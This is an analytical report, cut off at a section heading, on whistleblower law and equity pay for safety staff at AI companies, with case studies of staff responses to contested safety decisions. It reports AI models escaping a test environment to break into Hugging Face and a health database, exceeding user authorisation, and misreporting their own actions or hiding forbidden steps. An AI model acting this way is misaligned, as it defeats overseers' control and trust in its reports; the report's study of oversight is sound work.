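SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The OpenAI complaint relied on rules of this kind, which apply to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made staff give up their right to a whistleblower award. Such fines go to the government, though. The Dodd-Frank Act protects an employee from retaliation only if she reported to the SEC, not just to her manager, before her employer punished her.

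When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its staff also gained the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports to a supervisor. Google and Meta have long been listed, so their staff already had this protection, but OpenAI is still private and its employees generally lack it. Listing also gives Anthropic's staff more to report, because the company has described its risks and safeguards to investors in a prospectus and will have to keep them informed. A tester who reasonably believes that the company is misleading shareholders about a known fault can report that as a possible securities violation.

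But securities law protects investors, and a fault can be dangerous to the public yet too small to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A frank warning in the prospectus also makes it harder to claim that anyone misled shareholders. Listing its shares gives the company a new reason to keep staff quiet, because an employee who posts an unreleased test result may move the share price.

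California's SB 53 covers a tester whose job is to assess catastrophic risk, but may not cover an engineer who trains the same model and spots the same fault. The engineer could use the state's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees but requires a suspected breach of some law. SB 53 also requires that the danger come from a "catastrophic" risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model that gives dangerous advice to individual teenagers would probably not qualify.

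The part of SB 53 that covers breaches of its own rules may prove more useful. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company's framework commits it to holding back any model that hides forbidden steps in more than 1 per cent of trials. The tester with six omissions in 200 could report a launch as a possible breach, without having to show that anyone might die. But companies write their own frameworks, and a vague one gives staff few clear breaches to report.

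SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send the person who reported monthly updates on the company's response. If the company punishes that person, they have to show only that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch on child-safety and other grounds. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues remark that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation. Child-safety concerns would probably fall below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, so the law's easier burden of proof might not have helped her.

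Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It would cover all staff of AI companies, including contractors, and anyone who reasonably believes they have seen a violation. Employees would have six years to bring a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could win back their jobs and double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. No employment contract or arbitration clause could take these rights away, Whistleblower Network News reports. The limit on arbitration clauses would matter after the Wynn-Williams case, which Meta took to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

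The bill was still pending in November 2026. Senator Grassley's office announced that twenty-two groups had written to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support it. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes. But the Senate voted in July against starting debate on the defence bill and had not taken it up by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

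Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This might help the bill, since half of its original backers are Democrats and the incoming majority seems eager to investigate AI companies. But Grassley, the bill's main champion, will be in the minority.

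The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office has run an online tool for anonymous reports since late 2025. The Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, but staff can go straight to an authority. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have good reason to believe that the public faces an imminent danger. If an employer then dismisses or demotes a whistleblower, it must prove that it had another reason. No contract can waive these rights.

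The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger can itself be a breach. EU law is therefore broader in practice than the words "breaches of the AI Act" suggest. But it protects people who work in the EU, and most safety staff at the leading companies work in California or London. If Anthropic dismissed a researcher in San Francisco after she sent the AI Office a report, European law would probably do little for her.

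### Dangers that break no law

In July 2026 an OpenAI model being tested for hacking skills escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body. It is unclear whether existing US federal law would have protected her, because she could not have named a law that the company was breaking. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but the law that lets them do so does not apply to private companies. Nuclear and airline staff have their own protections, but AI staff have no federal equivalent.

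State law mostly has the same gap. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, since its law protects private employees who report such dangers even if they cannot identify a breach of the law. Under California's Silenced No More Act, exit agreements cannot stop workers from discussing harassment, discrimination and other unlawful conduct at work, but releasing a dangerous model may be lawful, so the Act may not cover it.

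Companies can reasonably worry that a danger test would be too loose, because almost any worrying result could look like a danger to somebody. A disappointed employee could then use the test to fight an ordinary launch decision. The words "substantial and specific" are meant to exclude vague fears, and US courts have applied them to federal employees for decades. The tester's six omissions probably wouldn't meet that standard, since she can't yet say what harm they would cause or whether the rise is real. Evidence that the model hid its conduct in 150 of 200 trials while running software at a hospital probably would.

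Britain already protects private-sector employees who report danger. The law protects a researcher at Google DeepMind in London who tells her employer that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, if she reasonably believes this and thinks reporting it is in the public interest. It also voids any contract term that would stop her from reporting. The conditions are stricter if she reports to someone outside the company, and Britain has no dedicated AI regulator for her to tell.

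Protection for reporting to an official also falls well short of what Kokotajlo wanted, which was to criticise OpenAI in public. The US laws in the table mostly protect private-sector employees who talk to the government or their superiors, and do little for those who talk to journalists. This limit is sensible for secrets, because an official can check a claim without publishing it. But opinions reveal no secrets, so the case for letting employers buy silence about them is weak. A short federal law banning non-disparagement clauses that cover safety concerns would help staff who have no breach to report and only want to say their company is moving too fast.

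### Paying whistleblowers

Even good protection is only meant to restore what an employee had before she spoke. The SEC also pays a reward of 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Legal 500 notes that the federal AI bill offers no reward.

The best-known evidence on rewards comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2010 paper by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than either the SEC or the auditors did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

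The researchers compared health care with other industries. Health care companies often sell to the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, against 14 per cent in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous cases. Health care differs from other industries in ways besides these rewards, and ordinary staff may notice overbilling more easily than false accounts. Still, the gap is large, and it fits the evidence that stock options are associated with silence.

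Whistleblower awards might have to be very large to offset the stock that AI staff hold. If reporting her company to a regulator gives a researcher with $4 million of unvested equity a 50 per cent chance of losing her job, her expected loss is $2 million. If one report in ten leads to an award, the award would have to be $20 million for her to break even. At the SEC's highest rate of 30 per cent, that would require a penalty of about $67 million, and the SEC has imposed penalties of that size. California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so even if the state paid out 30 per cent, which it doesn't, she would get at most $300,000 for each one.

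Some safety staff already want to report and mainly need to know that they won't be ruined. A rule that the company can't cancel their equity, including unvested equity, after a good-faith report would help them more than a reward. Rewards might matter more to colleagues without a strong sense of mission, such as an engineer who notices that a safety report leaves out a failed test. Rewards could also help staff get lawyers, since a lawyer may take a case for a share of the reward that she wouldn't take for legal fees alone.

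A reward creates another conflict of interest. An employee who could earn millions by finding a violation has a reason to interpret ambiguous results as one, just as a shareholder has a reason to explain them away. She may also wait for a small breach to grow, because the reward rises with the penalty, even though the public would gain most from an early warning. Paying only after the authorities confirm a violation limits false alarms but doesn't discourage waiting. A programme could discourage it by paying more for reports made before a launch.

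Rewards also depend on a penalty, which a company pays only if it has broken the law. The False Claims Act could apply to a developer that lied to a federal agency about the safety of a model it was selling, and the SEC could penalize one that lied to shareholders. The tester who thinks her company is honestly mistaken about six omissions would earn no reward through either.

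## What staff did when safety decisions were contested

Four public episodes since 2023 give some idea of what staff do in practice when they disagree with their company. In 2023 OpenAI's staff forced the board to reinstate the chief executive it had dismissed. In 2026 more than a thousand AI workers asked for a way to slow AI down, a researcher gave up his unvested stock to leave Anthropic, and OpenAI cancelled a launch after its own tests went badly. In each case, several motives could explain the conduct.

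### OpenAI's staff and the return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave staff no examples. A non-profit controlled the company, so the directors owed their duty to humanity and not to investors. Over the weekend the board appointed two interim chief executives in turn, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and Altman was back within five days.

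OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The company's collapse would have ended the sale, which went ahead after Altman returned.

The sale can't be the whole explanation, because too many people signed. At most 70 of the 770 staff did not sign. If only half of the staff stood to gain from the sale, then at least 315 of the other 385, or 82 per cent, still signed. But staff who could not sell yet also held stock that a collapse would have wiped out, so they may still have signed for financial reasons. Microsoft had said it would hire everyone, which made the threat less risky to make.

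Loyalty could also explain why staff signed the letter. Many liked Altman and said so publicly. The letter also listed signers by name, so anyone who held out would have been in a small and visible minority if he came back. That pressure would have led some people who privately agreed with the board to sign.

Distrust of the board's process is probably the easiest motive to defend. The signers complained that the directors had never given them written evidence, and an employee who thought Altman careless about safety could still object to losing him without an explanation. This motive doesn't fit Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director and knew the reasons for it. He signed anyway, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part and had never intended to harm the company.

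Some signers may have sincerely believed that Altman's return was best for the mission. The signers accused the directors of undermining the mission, and the company's collapse would have scattered the people working on safety. But they were threatening to move the work to Microsoft, which had no comparable duty to humanity. Someone who put the mission first could make that threat only if she was fairly sure she would never have to carry it out.

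Safety researchers behaved much like everyone else. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the superalignment team, both signed the staff letter against the board. Both resigned six months later, with Leike complaining that safety had come second to products. Their signatures can't have reflected lasting trust in Altman on safety. They may have thought OpenAI would be even worse without him, or changed their minds after he returned. Both left after the share sale, so their resignations don't rule out money as a motive for signing.

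It isn't clear that the staff saw this as a safety decision. The board had not mentioned safety in its announcement, and a law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If the directors had told the staff that in November, the response would have been a much better test of how people with stock treat a safety concern.

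### The letter asking for a way to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Its signers warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They said that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down now.

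*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, saved that day, with 1,134 signers. The total later passed 1,300. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. David Robinson and Jacob Coxon signed before they resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic, and so did OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes a count by Andrew Trask that compares the number of signers with each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

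| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Most of these people presumably held stock, so holding stock does not stop staff from asking for a possible slowdown. Anthropic's staff probably had more of their wealth tied to one AI company's prospects than Google's did, yet they signed at about five times the rate. If stock were the main reason people stayed quiet, one would expect the reverse. But Anthropic recruited heavily from the AI safety community and its chief executive had signed, and either could explain the gap. The Google figure is also rough, because some signers worked in parts of Google outside DeepMind.

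Signing the letter cost very little. If there was a 5 per cent chance that it would lead to a slowdown that cut share prices by 10 per cent, a signer with $10 million in stock would expect to lose $50,000 because of the letter. If each of the 1,134 signers contributed equally to that chance, her signature cost her about $44. Even that may be too high, because a slowdown that binds every company would let the leading companies keep their lead.

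The risk to her job was also small. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he credits OpenAI's researchers, which would make the letter look more like the staff's own work. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

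Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers, and others may have signed before they knew their company approved. But some seem to have felt uneasy about supporting a request that their own chief executive supported.

The Right to Warn letter of 2024 is a useful comparison because its 13 signers criticised their employers. Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The risk of signing doesn't explain all of the difference in the number of signers, because the public mood had changed by 2026 and the Hugging Face breach had frightened people inside the companies. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who had argued that the 2024 letter could weaken safety teams, signed the new letter.

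The letter's wording also helped it attract signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, accused the signers of understating the danger. He compared them to engineers who know that a bridge may well collapse but begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. thezvi agrees that the letter understates the danger but defends it as the strongest statement that so many people would sign. If that is right, the list of signers is long partly because the letter committed them to little.

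The signers' comments varied widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. A few came closer to criticising their employers. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen the pace pressure companies to cut corners on safety, but neither named a launch that should have been delayed.

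Earlier in 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" unless it dropped some of its guardrails for classified work. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, Engadget reports, although both companies were in talks about such work and could have lost business. Altman then told his staff that OpenAI would hold to the same limits. It is unclear whether the employees influenced him or he already agreed.

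### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon took a larger personal risk than anyone who signed a letter. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he moved to safety research only a week before he resigned on 8 September 2026. He had therefore barely worked in safety, and for most of his career he had helped build the systems he was warning about.

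He left two months before his six-month vesting cliff. The size of his grant isn't public. If it was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, staying two more months would have earned him an eighth of it, or $500,000. He has said the money barely affected his decision. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he also planned to leave the industry. That meant giving up any future grants from a rival.

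Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he feared it would. He said that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, and he thought people sometimes used excessive paranoia about OpenAI or China to justify pushing ahead. He accused the companies of doing too little safety work for the pressure they were under, but not of faking it. Nobody had overruled him on a launch, and he resigned to protest the direction of the whole industry.

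Conviction is the obvious explanation for Coxon's decision to leave and give up his unvested Anthropic stock. Daniel Kokotajlo had shown similar resolve in 2024, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. But Coxon's circumstances also made it easier to go. He had no vested Anthropic stock to protect, had worked with his colleagues there for only four months, and still had wealth in the form of OpenAI equity. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. His case could mean that unvested stock has little influence on people, or only that it had little influence on someone with other wealth and few ties.

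The employees who publicly backed him and stayed are at least as informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, Nolan reports. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they are. Both were probably giving up nothing, but both presumably held far more Anthropic stock than Coxon did, and the company was preparing to list its shares. A shareholder worried about the share price might have left out Hubinger's remark about the missing plan.

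Still, it was already well known that their employer tolerated this kind of warning, and Amodei had made similar ones himself. Marks also explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Staff at every level can hold and express that view while continuing to work on the next model.

Pachocki did much the same at OpenAI. In early September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Days later, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

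### Findings that stopped or delayed a model

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models are the best recent evidence that findings by a company's own staff can change what it does. But the first findings came from Hugging Face, which detected the July break-in and contained it days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI's staff were therefore slow to notice the most serious failure of the summer.

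OpenAI then paused some training, including some for its next model, Astra. OpenAI says that it paused for two weeks while it improved network controls and monitoring, and that it held back some larger runs until it had stricter security requirements. It restarted the main run on 28 August. On 7 August it had also announced that, after internal evaluations, it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, its most serious category. It expanded testing and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The evaluators' results clearly changed how OpenAI handled Astra, but OpenAI still released it in early September.

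Internal results did lead OpenAI to cancel the release of that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. The invented tester's six omissions were also reporting failures of this kind, though OpenAI hasn't published how often Astra's occurred.

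Part of the problem came from an improvement in Astra's persistence. The new version was less likely to give up on a hard task but sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain described this as a trade-off. A reviewer who looked only at how many tasks the model completed would have approved it.

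Safety staff were involved in this in at least two ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers flagged the behaviour in testing. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the public explanation that Jain, who runs the safety teams, then gave: the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It is not clear from these accounts who made the decision or whether any executive wanted to go ahead. The staff who ran the tests noticed the fault and judged it serious, but they may never have had to persist against a manager who disagreed.

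Commercial interests could also explain the cancellation. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company that cared only about sales might have held the model back too. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny because its models had broken into Hugging Face and gained access to an Australian health database, and another embarrassing failure would have been damaging. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, so the company lost an upgrade rather than its main product.

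Even if all of these reasons played a part, the safety staff did their job. They produced a result that nobody dismissed, and the company gave up a launch a day before its annual developer conference. Free Press Journal calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The test would be harder if executives badly wanted to launch a model with similar faults and had no replacement on sale. The closest known case may be that of a senior OpenAI safety executive who objected to a launch and lost her job in January 2026, but she and the company disagree about why.

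### Why the record can't settle the matter

Outsiders almost never hear of private objections that succeed. If a tester reports a fault and her manager delays the launch by a week so the team can fix it, journalists have nothing to report. This makes staff look more compliant than they are and makes good and bad companies hard to tell apart.

Suppose staff at two companies each notice 50 serious problems in a year. At the first company, they raise all of them, and managers usually listen. At the second, managers almost never listen, so staff have mostly stopped raising problems. At both, one person resigns publicly for every ten objections managers overrule.

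| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Problems staff notice | 50 | 50 |
| Problems they raise | 50 | 10 |
| Objections managers act on | 40 | 1 |
| Objections managers overrule | 10 | 9 |
| Public resignations | 1 | 0.9 |

Outsiders see about one resignation a year at each company, even though the first fixes 40 problems and the second fixes one. If the second company's staff gave up completely, it would have no public resignations and look like the better employer.

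A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. About nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign "Pacing the Frontier". Some may have feared for their stock or their standing. Others may have disagreed with it, agreed with Soares that it was too weak, preferred to work privately, or not heard about it in time. The published list doesn't show their reasons or how many of them were safety staff.

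Few staff speak out, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Coxon was one of more than 5,000 employees, and he was young, recently hired and new to safety work. The attention he received is also a poor guide to how much new information he had. Fortune (2026) notes that more senior people had given roughly the same warning at least four times since 2023, and it attributes the more than 100 million views of his posts to a public that had become readier to listen. A safety researcher who said the same thing to a less receptive public would be missing from a record like this one.

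The four episodes also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of stock. In 2023 the staff were defending a popular boss, and in 2026 the letter's signers had their bosses' approval. Coxon had spent almost no time at Anthropic, while the people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra had an established process to follow. To learn whether stock matters, one would need to compare people with large and small holdings who faced the same decision, and know what each said before it was made.

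Cases like these are better at disproving general claims than at measuring how often something happens. Coxon's case disproves the claim that nobody will give up equity over safety, and Hubinger's disproves the claim that staff with stock never criticise their company's readiness. The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that internal tests can stop a launch, but outsiders can't tell how often they do because companies don't publish how many models they released despite similar results.

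## Changing how safety staff are paid

A company can change how it pays safety staff without first proving that stock sways them. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (Scholl, 2024) makes the simplest proposal. Scholl argues that the people responsible for raising the alarm now stand to lose huge sums if they do. He considers this a far more basic failure than the ones people used to debate when they designed elaborate schemes for containing AI.

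An evaluator paid only in cash avoids both losses described earlier, because she has no shares that could fall in price and no unvested grant to forfeit. She could still lose her salary. Suppose she earns $1 million a year, would need six months to find an equally good job, and runs a 10 per cent risk of dismissal if she objects. Objecting would then cost her $50,000 on average, compared with $450,000 for the hypothetical researcher with $10 million in stock.

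### Objections to cash pay

Replacing safety staff's equity with cash would cost the company surprisingly little. One commenter on Scholl's post put a mid-level researcher's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it equity, so replacing the equity of 1,000 people would take about $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. For 100 people, it would take about $60 million a year, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing. *Startup Equity*, a blog post on pay at young companies, suggests that a company short of cash could sell investors the stock it would have granted and pay staff from the proceeds.

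Evaluators may bear the larger cost. In March 2025 investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 for an Anthropic share, according to Protos, and the shares listed at $83 in November 2026. A researcher granted $600,000 of stock at the earlier price would have held nearly $8.9 million at the listing. A colleague paid the same sum in cash would have had $600,000 plus any return from investing it elsewhere. That rise was not guaranteed, and the shares could still fall. But a company that promises "equal pay" in cash can only match the stock's value on the day of the grant, and candidates who expect the price to rise sharply will not consider the offer equal.

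A commenter who favoured cash on balance saw one argument for stock. If an evaluator holds as much stock as her colleagues, raising a concern costs her money too, which shows that she means it. Colleagues may also feel more loyalty to her and accept a painful decision more readily. Someone replied that the company should decide in advance how it will respond to a given level of risk, and that if the response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, the process is broken. The first commenter agreed, but did not expect any company to have a process that good. Shared stock may well make colleagues more willing to listen to an evaluator, but she first has to notice the problem and decide to raise it, and stock makes both harder.

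Someone must also decide who counts as an evaluator. Some people who discussed the proposal wanted it to cover all technical and policy staff, while others wanted it to cover only leaders, safety staff and red-teamers. Job titles are a poor guide, since an engineer on the launch team may choose which tests to run. A company could instead cover everyone whose signature or test result a launch decision relies on, but this would still miss some people, such as the manager who sets the tester's deadline.

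Any such line makes it harder to move between teams. An engineer who moves from a product team to the safety team would give up future grants, and she may not be able to sell the stock she has built up over years for months. Some of the engineers who know a model best would therefore never apply. A company could give newcomers a year to sell and let them advise during that time without signing off on anything.

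If only the testers were paid in cash, the executives who make the final decision would still hold stock. The testers might report faults more frankly, but to people who would each lose $2 billion on paper if the share price fell by 10 per cent. Executives might even discount the reports, reasoning that the testers have nothing to lose from a delay. Paying testers in cash would still give executives better information and leave a clearer record of what they overruled.

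Founders can't easily switch to cash, because their shares also carry votes. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, was about to start work on AI policy at a think tank. In the comments on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), Scholl asked whether the couple might convert her equity into cash. Karnofsky answered that the decision was hers, that giving up all of the shares could affect who governs the company, and that he could not claim to be impartial while married to its president, with or without the stock. His point about votes is weaker than it looks, because a company can create shares with votes but little value. Anthropic already separates the two by issuing shares with value but no votes. His point about marriage is harder to answer, and it applies in a milder form to anyone whose friends work on the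 model.

### Should safety staff take a pay cut?

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic write the document describing how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said he would manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see the stock lose value, but that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking equity at all, since his evaluation might suggest that further training was unsafe.

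Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He wrote that stock could bias an employee's beliefs, and that even employees who saw the danger clearly might prefer what benefited them as shareholders to what was best for the world. But he thought the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to give some of it away, and he valued the security and freedom it would bring and what it could do for a family. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider if his role or influence changed.

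Carlsmith then asked what the general rule should be, but didn't settle on an answer. He distinguished paying everyone at an AI company in cash, paying only safety staff in cash at the same level as others, paying safety staff substantially less, and informally expecting them to take very large voluntary cuts by refusing their equity. He worried that with lower pay, the many strong researchers who care somewhat about safety but also about money would drift towards jobs that make models more capable.

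Voluntary cuts also fail to reach the staff who care most about money, who will keep their stock and go on approving launches. If equity is two-thirds of a researcher's pay, refusing it leaves her with a third. The people who accept that will be the most scrupulous, who probably needed the precaution least, and those with savings or no dependants. Replacing equity with cash of equal value removes the same conflict without cutting anyone's pay.

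Voluntarily refusing equity can still be valuable for a few people whom outsiders need to trust. One participant cared more about Carlsmith refusing it than about other employees doing so, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to need that trust. Another pointed out that the best choice may depend on the audience. Outsiders often assume that companies warn of extinction to drum up business, so they find a speaker without stock more credible. Inside the company, someone who argues for a delay may be more persuasive if she can tell her colleagues that it will cost her money too.

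An Anthropic employee with equity replied that they had hardly ever thought about its value when they argued for something that would cost the company money. Someone answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, as the experiments on self-assessment also found. The employee accepted that strangers had no reason to take their word for it, but said other pressures were much stronger, including friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, and the fear of being wrong or hurting people's feelings. The employee may be right about this, since advisers on a flat fee in the E-Settle experiment also leaned towards their client. If safety staff are like those advisers, cash pay would fix the smaller part of the problem.

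### Auditors, officials and bank risk staff

American auditors may not own even one share in a company they audit. The rule, which the SEC enforces, also covers their supervisors, the other partners in the lead partner's office, and close family. But the client still pays the audit firm, and the auditors in the experiment by Moore and colleagues tended to favour a client whose shares they did not own.

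A ban like this also needs compliance checks. In 2000 an independent consultant reviewed PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the largest audit firms, after the SEC had found violations there. Nearly half of the firm's partners admitted at least one breach of the independence rules, and staff reported more than 8,000 in all, many of them investments connected with clients. The count doesn't show that any audit suffered.

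A criminal law bars US officials from taking part in government decisions that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. They can comply by standing aside from the decision (recusal) or selling the holding (divestment). Selling can trigger a large tax bill, so the government may let officials who must sell defer tax on the gain if they reinvest the proceeds in Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. Henry Paulson used this provision in 2006, when he left Goldman Sachs to run the Treasury and sold nearly $500 million of the bank's stock.

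Tax deferral would suit safety staff. An early Anthropic employee whose options cost 52 cents a share would owe tax on almost the whole sale price, which gives her a strong reason not to sell. Congress would have to extend the provision to private-sector employees, and it might hesitate to give a tax advantage to people who are already rich. Recusal is less useful because it needs an unconflicted colleague who can take over, and at an AI company the tester, her manager and the manager's manager all hold the same stock.

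Banks have dealt with the problem differently. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, said in its principles on pay that banks should pay risk staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and at a level that fits their importance. EU law adopted the same idea, and the EU's banking regulator says that most of these employees' pay should be fixed. A risk officer's bonus therefore doesn't fall because she blocked a deal that would have made a trading desk money.

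These rules still let risk staff hold bank stock, and EU law requires banks to pay at least half of larger bonuses in shares or similar instruments. This works tolerably at a bank with dozens of businesses, because one bad deal barely moves the share price. At a company that earns most of its money from a few models, the value of a tester's shares depends on the product they are checking.

### Did such rules change outcomes?

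The evidence on rules for auditors is limited because nearly every American auditor is subject to the same ban, which leaves no comparison group. Studies of drug approval and banking are more informative, although none tests exactly the change Scholl proposes.

The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues reviewed 221 of these meetings from 2001 to 2004 and examined how the votes would have gone without the members who had conflicts of interest. Most would have been less favourable to the drug, but the majority would not have changed. Removing conflicted people from a committee may therefore matter little when the vote is lopsided, but it could matter more when reasonable people would disagree, as with six omissions in 200 trials.

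Genevieve Pham-Kanter later studied the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker were more likely to vote for the drug, while those who also had ties to its competitors showed no clear bias. The finding is correlational, and a company may seek out experts who already like its product. But it suggests that financial ties affect judgment less when they don't all favor the same answer.

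In an experiment by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper, experienced loan officers in India assessed real past loan applications under different pay schemes. They rated the same loans as significantly less risky under schemes that rewarded freer lending than under schemes that rewarded good loans and punished bad ones. So the form of pay changed what trained professionals believed about a risk, and advocates of cash pay fear the same is happening at AI companies. But the sums were far smaller than a stock grant, and the officers' judgments did not affect any borrower.

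Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli compared large American banks by the strength and independence of their risk management, measured partly by the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. This may be because careful banks appoint strong risk officers, and the measure doesn't separate pay from rank. Still, the result counts against paying safety staff less, since the banks that did better tended to have well-paid, powerful risk officers.

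### Arrangements short of cash

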